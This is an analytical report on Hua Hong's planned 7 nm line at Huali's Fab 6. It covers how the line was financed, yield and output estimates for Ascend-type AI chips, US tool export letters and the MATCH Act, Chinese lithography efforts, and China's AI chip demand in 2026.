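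The exchange asked whether Hua Hong Group would still have other foundry businesses after the sale. The listed company named Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing and two others, which it called only "Company A" and "Company B". It said that only Company A and its subsidiaries would do foundry work outside the listed company, so Huali and Company B must be subsidiaries of Company A. These companies make logic chips below 40 nm, while the listed company keeps everything at 40 nm and above.

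This answer doesn't name Fab 6, but the fab's 28 nm and 22 nm processes clearly link it to Company A. Its direct owner is most likely Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing, given that company's history with Huali Micro. The 7 nm machines could also belong to Company A itself or to Company B, whose business has the same description. Hua Hong Group controls all three companies, and none is part of the listed company.

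Huali Micro's reported assets are also too small to include an advanced plant. In the summary of its takeover report, Hua Hong Semiconductor calculates that including Huali Micro would have raised total assets on its 2025 balance sheet from 100.1 billion yuan to 106.1 billion. The company spent more than twice that 6 billion yuan difference on plants and equipment in 2025 alone, all of it for older processes.

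Huali Micro's research spending also suggests that it was not paying for 7 nm development, which would have required much higher and rising spending. It spent 245 million yuan on research in 2025, a quarter less than the year before. About half went to display driver chips, and the rest to memory chips and older logic and radio chips. The company says it cut spending because some projects had finished and others overlapped with the listed company's own work.

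A simpler reason for the takeover is that the listed company and Huali Micro both made chips at 65/55 nm and 40 nm, and stock market rules discourage a parent from competing with its own listed subsidiary. When the company listed in Shanghai in 2023, Hua Hong Group promised to transfer Huali Micro to it within three years. In a notice in 中国证券报 (2023), a financial newspaper, the group also said that the listed company would concentrate on specialty processes and Shanghai Huali on advanced logic. Specialty processes are for products such as image sensors and power chips that don't need the smallest transistors.

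Trading began on 7 August 2023, according to Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), so the three years ended in August 2026. The group had therefore committed to the sale about two years before the 7 nm research began. Keeping Fab 6 out of the sale fits the division of work that the group described in 2023. It may also give the listed company, which has customers in the United States, Europe and Japan, some protection from restrictions aimed at advanced chips.

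### Where the 7.56 billion yuan goes

The exchange asked for a breakdown of the money as well, and 华虹半导体 supplied one.

| Use | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| A new line for finishing image sensors | 2,530 |
| Replacing and upgrading machines on Huali Micro's existing line | 765 |
| Developing a process for power-management chips | 562 |
| Repaying debt | 675 |
| Working capital and advisers' fees | 3,025 |

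Slightly more than half is for Huali Micro, and none of the three projects involves an advanced process. The largest is for back-side illumination, a technique in which light enters an image sensor from behind, where no wiring blocks it. Huali Micro can't do this step itself and has been paying Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing to do it, but expects to finish its own line in 2027.

This project is the only clear way for the new money to reach the probable owner of Fab 6. Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing does back-side illumination only for Huali Micro and won't need its machines for that work afterwards, so Huali Micro plans to buy some of them. They originally cost 558.55 million yuan, about 7% of the total raised, but Huali Micro may well pay less because they are used. Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing could spend the proceeds on 7 nm equipment, though it would lose a regular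 customer. If the machines are in Fab 6, removing them would also free some floor space.

The filing is less specific about the 3 billion yuan of working capital, but it limits its use to the listed company and its wholly owned subsidiaries. The listed company forecasts a shortfall of 14.9 billion yuan over 2026 to 2028, mainly because of debt repayments and 40.9 billion yuan of planned investment in its own plants. That figure is probably too high, because the company was using it to justify the share sale and assumed a gross margin of 10%, when the combined business had almost 20% in 2025. Still, a company with such large plans of its own is unlikely to have much money to spare for its parent's 7 nm line.

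The listed company paid the whole 8.27 billion yuan price for Huali Micro in new shares, so Hua Hong Group got no cash from that sale either. The group received about 124 million of the shares and can't sell them for three years.

The dates also make it unlikely that the deal paid for the first 7 nm wafers. 华虹半导体 announced the securities regulator's approval on 8 July 2026. Shanghai's market regulator registered the transfer of Huali Micro on 3 September (黄, 2026, *收购华力微！“半导体巨头”华虹宏力股本完成变更，12英寸产能迎来补强*), and the sellers had their shares by 9 September. 华虹半导体 raised the full 7.56 billion yuan by selling 59,005,825 new shares at 128.06 yuan each. It completed their registration on 3 December, and the cash arrived only weeks before Huali's 7 nm capacity was due. The company could start its projects earlier with its own money and repay itself afterwards, but only for the uses in the breakdown.

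Another of the sellers, Shanghai's state chip fund, received about 31 million shares, worth 3.9 billion yuan at the December price. It can sell them after six months and could invest the proceeds in Fab 6, but not before March 2027. The money for the line's first machines must have come from elsewhere, most likely from Hua Hong Group, other state investors or bank loans.

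## How many AI chips a few thousand wafers a month could yield

At 3,000 wafers a month, Huali could make enough logic dies for about 900,000 AI chips a year if the dies are fairly small and its defect rate is no higher than SMIC's probably is. With larger dies and twice the defect rate, the same wafers would supply about 45,000 chips. Huali's yield is unknown, and it affects output far more than whether "a few thousand" means 3,000 wafers or 5,000.

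### Dies on a wafer

The number of whole dies on a round wafer is roughly

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter (300 mm) and S is the area of one die in mm². The term πd²/4S is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The term πd/√(2S) is an allowance for incomplete dies at the rim, and equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

Two recent Huawei AI chips, the Ascend 950 and the 910C, each use two dies. For the 950's dies, which are about 400 mm² each by Epoch AI's figures, the formula gives 177 minus 33, or about 143 per wafer. For the 910C's 665 mm² dies, it gives 106 minus 26, or about 80. A wafer with no defects would therefore supply 71 chips like the 950 or 40 like the 910C.

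CSIS also gets about 80 for the larger die, and Wccftech reports that Morgan Stanley gets 78. The formula slightly overestimates the counts because it ignores the gaps needed for sawing and the strip that foundries leave unused at the wafer's edge. Allowing for a 3 mm strip would lower the counts to 137 and 77, a reduction of less than 5%.

The 950 may also need more silicon than its two logic dies. Epoch AI describes a purported image of one version that appears to show I/O dies on either side of the logic dies. I/O dies handle the chip's outside connections, and designers often use an older process for them. If Huali had to make them on its 7 nm line, it would get fewer chips from each wafer.

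### Dies that work

In the simplest yield model, with D fatal defects per square centimetre scattered at random, the share of dies of area S that work is

Y = exp(−S × D)

with S now in cm².

No one has published a defect density for Huali or SMIC, but Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone processor from SMIC, which implies 0.26 defects per cm², or about 184 per wafer. At that density, the yield would be 35% for the smaller die and 18% for the larger one. Each wafer would supply 51 good smaller dies, enough for 25 chips, or 14 good larger dies, enough for seven.

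The 70% yield is the top of CSIS's range for SMIC's phone processors, and the bottom of that range, 50%, would mean almost twice as many defects. But a defect density of 0.26 also roughly fits the Ascend yield that CSIS's sources reported, so it is a reasonable starting point for SMIC's process. It is probably too low for a new line at Huali, even one that uses the same process under licence.

The table gives a year's output for that defect density and for two worse ones. It rests on these assumptions:

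- Huali starts 3,000 or 5,000 wafers every month for twelve months. The Reuters report in Dawn gives only "a few thousand".
- All the wafers go to a single AI chip design, with two 400 mm² dies like the Ascend 950 or two 665 mm² dies like the 910C. No source says that Huali will make either chip.
- Defects are random, and only fully working dies count.
- Every chip survives packaging, and there is enough memory for all of them.

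| Defects per cm² | Yield on a 137 mm² phone die | Yield on a 400 mm² die | 950-type chips a year, at 3,000 / 5,000 wafers a month | Yield on a 665 mm² die | 910C-type chips a year, at 3,000 / 5,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (SMIC, from Epoch AI's assumption) | 70% | 35% | 910,000 / 1,520,000 | 18% | 260,000 / 430,000 |
| 0.52 (twice as many) | 49% | 12% | 320,000 / 540,000 | 3% | 45,000 / 76,000 |
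| 0.78 (three times as many) | 34% | 4% | 110,000 / 190,000 | 0.6% | 8,000 / 13,000 |

Doubling the defect density squares the yield, which reduces output most for large dies. Output falls to about a third for the 950-type chip and to less than a fifth for the 910C-type. With three times as many defects, Huali would need between four and five wafers to make one 910C-type chip. Customers would be unlikely to order at that yield, so the line would be useful only for smaller dies or for development.

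Designers can lose fewer chips to defects by splitting each chip into more, smaller dies. If a designer replaced the two 400 mm² dies with four of 200 mm², a wafer would supply 45 chips instead of 25 at 0.26 defects per cm², and 27 instead of nine at twice that density. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the links between dies take up area and each extra die adds a chance of packaging failure. Still, this is probably the best option for a designer who has to use an immature line. The report in Dawn doesn't give the size of Biren's dies.

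### How the yield could differ

A common formula that allows for the clustering of real defects is

Y = (1 + SD/a)^(−a)

where a smaller a means more clustering. With a = 2, and with D adjusted so that the phone chip still has a 70% yield, the yields rise to 41% for the 400 mm² die and 26% for the 665 mm² one. A year at 3,000 wafers a month would then supply about 1.05 million 950-type chips or 380,000 of the 910C type. The simple model may therefore be too pessimistic about the larger die by about a third.

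Neither formula covers problems that affect a whole wafer, such as a badly aligned layer or a faulty etch. These can ruin small dies as easily as large ones. They are probably more common on a new line, where engineers are still adjusting the machines.

Some reported yields are also much higher. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* repeats the Financial Times figure of nearly 40%, which CSIS's sources dispute. At 40%, 3,000 wafers a month would supply about 580,000 910C-type chips a year, more than twice the number in the table. The article also says that Ascend production first became profitable at that yield. If this is right, Huali could well lose money on large AI chips at first, and would need high prices or state support to keep making them.

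Wccftech reports that Morgan Stanley expects SMIC's yield on Ascend dies to reach 70% by 2027. That yield would raise the 910C-type figure to about a million, but it would require a defect density roughly a fifth of what the phone chip implies. The forecast looks optimistic even for SMIC, unless the bank is counting dies with faulty parts switched off as good. Huali is very unlikely to reach that yield in the line's first year.

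Packaging losses are smaller and easier to allow for. CSIS's sources say that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, and Epoch AI assumes 80% when estimating how much memory Huawei has used. At those rates, the 910,000 chips of the 950 type fall to 680,000 to 730,000, and the 260,000 of the 910C type to about 190,000 to 205,000.

The two types also differ in computing power. Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated processing power of one Nvidia H100. It rates an Ascend 950 at about half an H100, and its totals for 2026 imply about 0.8 for a 910C. Before packaging losses, 910,000 Ascend 950s would provide about 460,000 H100-equivalents, and 260,000 910Cs about 200,000. Making the 950, with its smaller dies, would therefore yield 3.5 times as many chips but 2.3 times as much computing power.

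### When the chips would appear

Huali aims to reach its target monthly output by the end of 2026, so the annual figures apply to 2027 at the earliest. Even if the line reaches 3,000 wafers a month in December 2026, it will add almost nothing to China's supply of AI chips that year.

Epoch AI assumes that memory wafers take five months from start to finished chip, which is also about right for logic wafers at an efficient foundry. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a 7 nm wafer and another 30 to 60 days to package the chips. At that pace, wafers that Huali started in December 2026 would become finished chips in May 2027.

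SMIC seems to be slower. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about six months to process a wafer for an Ascend 910C, and two more for packaging and assembly. The December wafers would then become chips in August. Tom's Hardware attributes this mainly to multipatterning, but notes that TSMC's first 7 nm processes also relied on DUV machines and took far less time. It suggests that SMIC may have fewer of the better lithography machines, slower tools or less automation. Huali wouldn't necessarily inherit those problems along with SMIC's process, though a new line has its own delays. The first chips in volume are therefore likely around mid-2027, or somewhat later if Huali works at SMIC's pace.

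A gradual ramp from 500 wafers in July 2026 to 3,000 in December would make little difference. With a five-month lag, only July's wafers would become finished chips by the end of the year. They would yield about 13,000 chips of the 950 type or 3,600 of the 910C type, if no wafers were used to test the process. With an eight-month lag, no chips would be finished by then.

The lag also reduces chip output in 2027. If volume production starts in December 2026 and stays at 3,000 wafers a month, eight months' worth of wafers will become chips by the end of 2027 with the shorter lag, and five months' worth with the longer one. At SMIC's assumed defect density, that is about 610,000 or 380,000 chips of the 950 type, compared with 910,000 from a full year's wafers. For the 910C type, it is about 170,000 or 107,000. Once the line is full, the lag no longer reduces monthly output.

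A slow line also takes longer to improve. Engineers raise the yield by changing a step and studying the dies that result. They can measure wafers partway through, but the final test comes only at the end. If processing takes six months, Huali can complete two rounds of changes and tests a year. CSIS notes that low production volume also slowed learning at SMIC, and Huali plans to make far fewer wafers than SMIC.

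The longer processing time would also delay Biren. At SMIC's pace, prototypes from a March tape-out would have arrived in September instead of June. Testing would take two or three months and a volume order another eight, so Biren would have its first chips for sale in July or August 2027. Foundries often rush prototypes through ahead of other wafers, however, so Biren's may have arrived sooner.

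### The planned line next to SMIC's

With SMIC's own capacity so uncertain, the size of Huali's contribution depends heavily on the estimate chosen for comparison.

| Compared with | Wafers a month | 3,000 as a share | 5,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's 7 nm production in early 2025 (CSIS) | 20,000 | 15% | 25% |
| SMIC's advanced capacity, end of 2025 (Patel and colleagues) | 45,000 | 7% | 11% |
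| SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 (Patel and colleagues) | 60,000 | 5% | 8% |
| SMIC's wafers for AI chips by 2027, at best (Morgan Stanley in Wccftech) | 18,000 | 17% | 28% |
| China's target for advanced chips (Nikkei Asia) | 100,000 | 3% | 5% |

SMIC will probably have expanded beyond 20,000 wafers a month by the time Huali's wafers become chips, so a 15% to 25% share for Huali is likely too high.

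But SMIC uses most of its advanced wafers for phone processors and other products, so its total capacity is a poor comparison for AI chips. Morgan Stanley figures reported by Wccftech put SMIC's output of wafers mainly for Ascend chips at 7,000 a month in 2025 and at most 18,000 by 2027. If Huali used its whole line for AI chips, its 3,000 to 5,000 wafers a month would equal 43% to 71% of the 2025 figure. Huawei could also want phone processors from the line, though.

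JP Morgan expected Chinese foundries to supply Huawei with 800,000 to 850,000 dies in 2026 and Cambricon with 300,000 to 350,000, counted as if each die measured 700 mm², according to Tom's Hardware. At the defect density assumed for SMIC, Huali could make about 440,000 good dies of that size in a full year at 3,000 wafers a month, slightly more than half of Huawei's expected supply and well above Cambricon's. At twice that defect density, it would make only about 71,000.

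The first stage of Huali's line would provide only 4% to 6% of the increase needed to raise China's output from 20,000 advanced wafers a month to the national target of 100,000 reported by Nikkei Asia. Huali plans to expand the line later, but SMIC would still have to build most of the new capacity.

### What 20,000 wafers a month can make

By the same calculation, 20,000 SMIC wafers a month at 0.26 defects per cm² would supply about 285,000 good 910C-type dies a month, or 3.4 million a year. The claim by Patel and colleagues that this many wafers could make "millions" of Ascend dies therefore holds for a year, but not for the month they give. Even two million good dies a month would take about 140,000 wafers at an 18% yield, more than the national target.

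Patel and colleagues also say SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. They forecast 60,000 wafers a month for 2026, which would give 10 million good dies a year at an 18% yield and 23 million at 40%, so the claim is plausible.

Their estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports it, looks too high. They expect Huawei to get more than five million 910B dies if SMIC gives Ascend chips half of its output, even with a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months is 90,000 wafers, with room for about 7.2 million dies. Getting five million good dies would require a 69% yield. A 50% yield would give 3.6 million, and an 18% yield about 1.3 million.

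Patel and colleagues make a more modest and more plausible claim, that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. If they mean a million dies a year and a total capacity of 45,000 wafers a month, the yield would have to be at least 23%, only slightly above the figure from CSIS's sources.

CSIS made a similar estimate for SMIC's target of 50,000 wafers a month. Assuming 80 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, it calculated 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs before packaging losses. The same method gives Huali 24,000 910Cs a month from 3,000 wafers, or 288,000 a year, about 12% more than the exponential model.

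Even at SMIC's assumed defect density, 20,000 wafers a month could yield 1.7 million 910Cs or 6.1 million 950s a year before packaging losses. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, most of them 950s. Phone processors use many of the wafers, and a memory shortage limits how many dies can become finished chips. If all 1.5 million Ascends were 950s, they would need about 4,900 wafers a month, or 6,200 if one chip in five were lost in packaging. A Huali line making 5,000 wafers a month could come close to supplying the logic dies for Huawei's whole 2026 output, but only if it matched SMIC's assumed defect density and the dies were as small as the 950's.

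## American tool restrictions and the state of the line, April to December 2026

In late April 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered several American companies to stop shipping certain chipmaking tools to two Hua Hong plants. Reuters reported the order on 28 April, six weeks after its report on the 7 nm line, in an article carried by The Standard in Hong Kong. Two people familiar with the matter said the department had sent letters to at least a handful of companies the week before. Sources believed these included Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers. The department declined to comment, and the three companies didn't respond.

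The letters cover Fab 6, where Huali is developing its 7 nm process, and a plant called Fab 8a. American officials believe the two plants may make China's most sophisticated chips. Fab 8a doesn't appear on the company's website, and Reuters's sources thought it was still under construction. Reuters doesn't report who owns it or what it will make. Huali may plan to use it for the later expansion that Reuters mentioned in March, but no source confirms this.

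The order took the form of "is-informed" letters, in which the department informs a company that it now needs a licence to ship particular goods to a particular customer. The requirement applies at once, whereas a published rule can take months to write. However, it binds only the company that receives the letter, not every exporter as a rule would. The day after the Reuters report, FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether other American manufacturers had received letters or whether the ban covered more Hua Hong plants. The text of the letters isn't public, and Reuters describes the restricted goods only as tools "and other materials", so they may or may not include spare parts.

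American policy already restricted sales to Chinese plants that make advanced chips, but it is hard to know which plants those are. Only 28 nm and 22 nm processes are publicly listed for Fab 6, so a supplier could reasonably have treated it as a plant that makes older-generation chips until the supplier received a letter about it.

The department sometimes turns its letters into rules. In 2022 it sent letters to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips and to the same three toolmakers about advanced plants in China, and later wrote the restrictions into rules that apply to more companies. It hasn't always done this under the Trump administration, and no published rule on Fab 6 or Fab 8a seems to have followed by early December 2026. On 4 June, China's Commerce Ministry criticised a step the department had taken in the spring to close what the department called chip-related loopholes. Xinhua's *China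 says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reports the criticism but doesn't describe the step, so it isn't clear whether the step concerned chipmaking tools.

### Huawei's reported plan to move production

Other sources told Reuters for the April article that Huawei was planning to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. In March, Reuters had named only Biren as a user of the line.

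Reuters doesn't say how many people described the plan, which chip Huawei would move, when, or how many wafers it would need. The plan is still plausible, because it would make Huawei less dependent on SMIC, and Huawei's existing Ascend designs should need little rework if Huali is using SMIC's process.

If Huawei moves production to Huali, the extra chips may not be Huawei's, because SMIC could use the wafers Huawei gives up for phone processors or another designer's AI chips. China's total supply would still grow by whatever Huali makes. Biren would probably get few wafers, since a line making a few thousand a month would have little left for a small customer after Huawei took its share.

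### What the American tools do

The three firms don't make the lithography machines that print the patterns. They supply much of the equipment for the steps before and after.

| Step | What it does | Main American suppliers | Why it matters more at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Cuts the printed pattern into the material underneath | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Multipatterning adds etching steps, and the fins are thin and easy to damage |
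| Deposition | Coats the wafer with thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research | The film on the sides of the printed lines sets the width of the final features |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks that layers line up | KLA | There are more patterns to align, and smaller flaws can ruin a die |

A plant without EUV machines needs more of these tools, because each halving of the line spacing adds a round of coating and etching. A shortage of such tools, not of lithography machines, held SMIC back in 2024.

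The scarcest type of machine sets a line's capacity. If Huali had enough lithography and deposition machines for 3,000 wafers a month but enough etching machines for 1,000, it could make only 1,000. Even a tiny line needs at least one machine of almost every type. If Biren was already using the line for a prototype by March, Fab 6 must have had almost every type before the letters went out.

Those machines still work, but the letters can stop delivery of the additional ones Huali needs to go from test batches to thousands of wafers a month, so the expansion is at more risk than the tests. Fab 8a is even more exposed because it is still under construction and has few machines or none. It is not known how many of Fab 6's tools had arrived by late April, but that number probably determines whether Huali could meet its year-end target.

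One of Reuters's sources said that American suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant under construction or one converting to more advanced chips. That is a lot for a line of this size. On the rough assumption that equipment for a 7 nm line costs about $200 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, a line making 3,000 to 5,000 wafers a month would need $600 million to $1 billion of equipment, some of it lithography machines from other countries. Losses in the billions would make more sense if Fab 8a or Huali's later expansion is large.

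Installed machines also need parts and repairs. SMIC's experience suggests that a plant can cope without the manufacturer's engineers, at least for a while. Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC made the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro partly with American machines bought before the October 2022 restrictions. After the rules took effect, American suppliers began withdrawing their staff from China, and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers. Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines there.

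### Slowing the line or replacing the tools

Reuters wrote that the April letters could slow China's chipmaking drive, but that Hua Hong might replace the American tools with tools from China or other countries.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the letters "an overdue and welcome first step" but said they would have no effect unless they covered every shipment from American toolmakers, including those from overseas subsidiaries. All three companies have factories outside the United States. If the letters cover only goods shipped from the United States, a subsidiary in Asia could send the same machine to Fab 6, and the restriction would change little. Reuters doesn't report whether the letters cover shipments from subsidiaries.

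Japanese suppliers are another possibility. Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition machines compete directly with the American ones. The company has sold key inputs to Chinese firms, according to FDD, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls. FDD concedes that Washington can't fully prevent China from building up its foundries, but it wants the United States to press Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their own controls, and to consider claiming control over foreign tools that contain American technology.

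Chinese toolmakers have also grown quickly. Naura, AMEC and Piotech, which make etching or deposition machines, had record revenues in 2025, according to Morales in *US stops exports of tools to China's number two chip maker*. At AMEC's anniversary celebration on 1 August 2026, Bai Peng, chairman of Hua Hong's listed company, 华虹半导体, promised deeper joint development with AMEC and faster large-scale use of Chinese equipment. The listed company doesn't make 7 nm chips, but its sister companies would presumably have access to the same suppliers.

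Engineers tune each step of a process to a particular machine, so an etching machine from a new supplier can need weeks or months of adjustment before the dies work as well as they did before. Huali would lose some of the benefit of copying SMIC's process if it had to use different equipment. Inspection machines are probably the hardest to replace, because China's toolmakers are weaker in that area. Without good inspection machines, engineers take longer to find what is ruining the dies.

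The letters probably slow Huali rather than stop it. SMIC's shortage shows that a lack of American tools can hold back a 7 nm plant, but SMIC got around it by obtaining machines from other Chinese companies. Huali needs far fewer machines than SMIC did and might take some from Fab 6's older lines. But its 7 nm yield would probably be lower at first, while engineers adjusted the process to the replacement machines.

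The Chinese government's first public response was mild. Morales reports that Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China hoped the United States would help keep supply chains stable and trade running smoothly. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, which may explain the mild tone. The Commerce Ministry was blunter in June, when its spokesperson, He Yongqian, accused the United States of repeatedly abusing export controls in the name of national security and urged it to end its discriminatory measures.

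### Chinese lithography machines

The April letters went to American companies, so they don't affect ASML's lithography machines. A small line doesn't need many of those. Suppose a 7 nm wafer takes 35 exposures on an immersion machine. Suppose also that the machine runs 70% of the time and prints 275 wafers an hour, roughly the rated speed of a modern ASML model. One machine could then handle about 4,000 wafers a month. A real plant would need several, since some layers need different settings and machines break down, but Huali may already have enough in its 28 nm line. Chinese lithography machines would matter more if the line later expanded or if the Netherlands stopped ASML from supplying and servicing its machines in China.

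Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, makes the best-known Chinese lithography machine. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC was testing the machine in September 2025. SiCarrier, the toolmaker that supported the 7 nm research at Fab 6, owns shares in Yuliangsheng. Reuters describes SiCarrier as Huawei-backed, though Huawei denies any affiliation.

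A year later, the Financial Times reporters Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu described Huawei as the coordinator of China's whole effort to build DUV machines. According to Stanciuc's account of their report in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026), Huawei invests in the suppliers and persuades chip plants to try their products. SMIC was still testing Yuliangsheng's machine, and Huawei was testing it on its own production lines. Plants are normally reluctant to test an unproven machine, because it can ruin wafers they could otherwise sell.

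Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* adds that the machine is a 28 nm model, and that SMIC was using it with multipatterning to make 7 nm class chips. Huali would use it the same way. But a test doesn't show how many wafers the machine can print per hour or how many of the resulting dies work.

Reported production targets differ. Yuliangsheng aimed to build twelve DUV machines by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. In July, The Information had reported that a state-backed Shanghai company planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters article published by The Straits Times, identifies that company as Aishengna. Aishengna shares an address with Yuliangsheng and has taken in teams from it and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment,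 an older lithography company. The two figures therefore probably describe the same programme, and adding them would count the same machines twice.

The Information's sources expected Aishengna to deliver machines in 2026 to SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and Hua Hong Semiconductor. The listed company used the name Hua Hong Semiconductor until May, and its plants work at 40 nm and above, so the machines could go to one of those plants instead of Fab 6. Reuters's source said that Aishengna's machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts said that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers.

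Reliance on foreign parts may also limit production. The Financial Times's sources said that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it supplies lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources told the newspaper that such parts may be available second-hand in China. If Yuliangsheng buys its lenses second-hand, it can build only as many machines as it can find lenses for. Huawei has invested in a Chinese optics maker, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, and in RSLaser, which is developing a light source to replace those of Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer.

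UBS estimates that China's lithography technology is about where ASML's was in 2004, and that Chinese machines need several more years to approach ASML's productivity. Huali is therefore very likely to rely on ASML machines for its first few thousand wafers a month, whichever tools it uses for etching and deposition.

### The MATCH Act

In early April 2026, a few weeks before the letters, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill that would affect those ASML machines, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (H.R. 8170 in the House). According to Tom's Hardware, it would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law. An automated summary, *Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, lists Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC. The summary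 is a weak source, but Hua Hong's inclusion would fit the April letters.

The bill works mainly through America's allies, because the DUV machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. It would give those countries 150 days to match American restrictions, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026). If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology. It would do this through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims control over some goods made abroad.

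The committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also covers servicing. It would require American officials to seek allied controls under which governments would normally refuse exports to key chip plants and require a licence to service the equipment there. The servicing control could hurt Huali more than the April letters because it would affect machines already in Fab 6. Without specialist repair, a lithography machine that drifts out of alignment soon stops being useful for 7 nm chips.

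The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Lawmakers had also softened it by removing a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and are mostly useful for memory chips.

The MATCH Act's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks' office, said that an amendment to the Senate's version would include the act and two bills on AI chips. Beijing denounced the move, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

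The outcome was still open in early December. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last that the package needed. But five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, as saying that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time.

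The Dutch government wants to stop it. Its foreign trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was on the way to Washington that week to argue that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. According to IO+, China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

Even if Congress passed the act in December, the 150 days for allies would run until about May 2027. The act therefore can't explain a missed target in 2026, but it could affect Huali's expansion. The prospect of a ban also gives Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy ASML machines while they still can.

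### The line at the end of 2026

No public report from May to early December 2026, in English or Chinese, appears to show whether Huali reached, missed or changed its target. The last report on the plan itself is the April Reuters article, which repeated the March target.

The listed company's results almost certainly exclude Fab 6, so they can't show the state of the 7 nm line. In 华虹宏力's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), the company's third-quarter report, Bai attributes the growing demand to products such as microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips. The company's research spending fell by 25% from a year earlier to 429 million yuan, which is further evidence that another part of the group is paying for the 7 nm work. Its AI-related plans are for silicon photonics, which moves data with light, and power management chips, according to Li's *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion* (2026).

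On 4 December, Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed company, told investors that it was still installing and adjusting equipment for the third phase of its Wuxi plant and would start production there in 2027. That project is separate from the 7 nm line, which is in a different city, but it shows how far ahead a chipmaker has to install its tools. If Huali needed even a few months for the same work, most of its machines would have had to reach Fab 6 by late summer for the line to be ready in December. Some of them may well have been on order but not yet delivered when the letters arrived in April.

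Huali's silence is weak evidence of whether it succeeded, because the letters gave it even more reason to keep quiet. A firm like TechInsights would also have had no chips to take apart yet, because wafers started in late 2026 wouldn't become finished AI chips until around mid-2027.

The letters make a late or smaller start more likely than it looked in March. Fab 6 was probably still running 7 nm wafers at the end of the year, since it already had the machines it needed for tests before the restrictions. It is unknown whether it could start 3,000 wafers a month or only a few hundred.

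## China's demand for domestic AI chips in 2026

Demand for Chinese AI chips can mean the chips customers order from Chinese designers, the chips they would buy if anyone could supply them, or the computing power Chinese AI companies need from any source. Chinese designers shipped roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million AI chips in the first half of 2026. Nobody seems to have published figures for the other two meanings, but both are clearly larger, so a working line at Huali would easily find customers.

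### Orders, unmet demand and computing needs

The best evidence on orders is the market research firm IDC's count of AI chips shipped in China from January to June 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, or 34% of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%. These figures imply a total of about 2 million, and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, gives IDC's total as 2.008 million.

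Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had another 19%. The last 19% was split in unknown proportions between six smaller Chinese suppliers and foreign companies other than Nvidia. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the Chinese share above 50% in July. That fits IDC's count if the smaller Chinese suppliers had at least a sixth of that last 19%.

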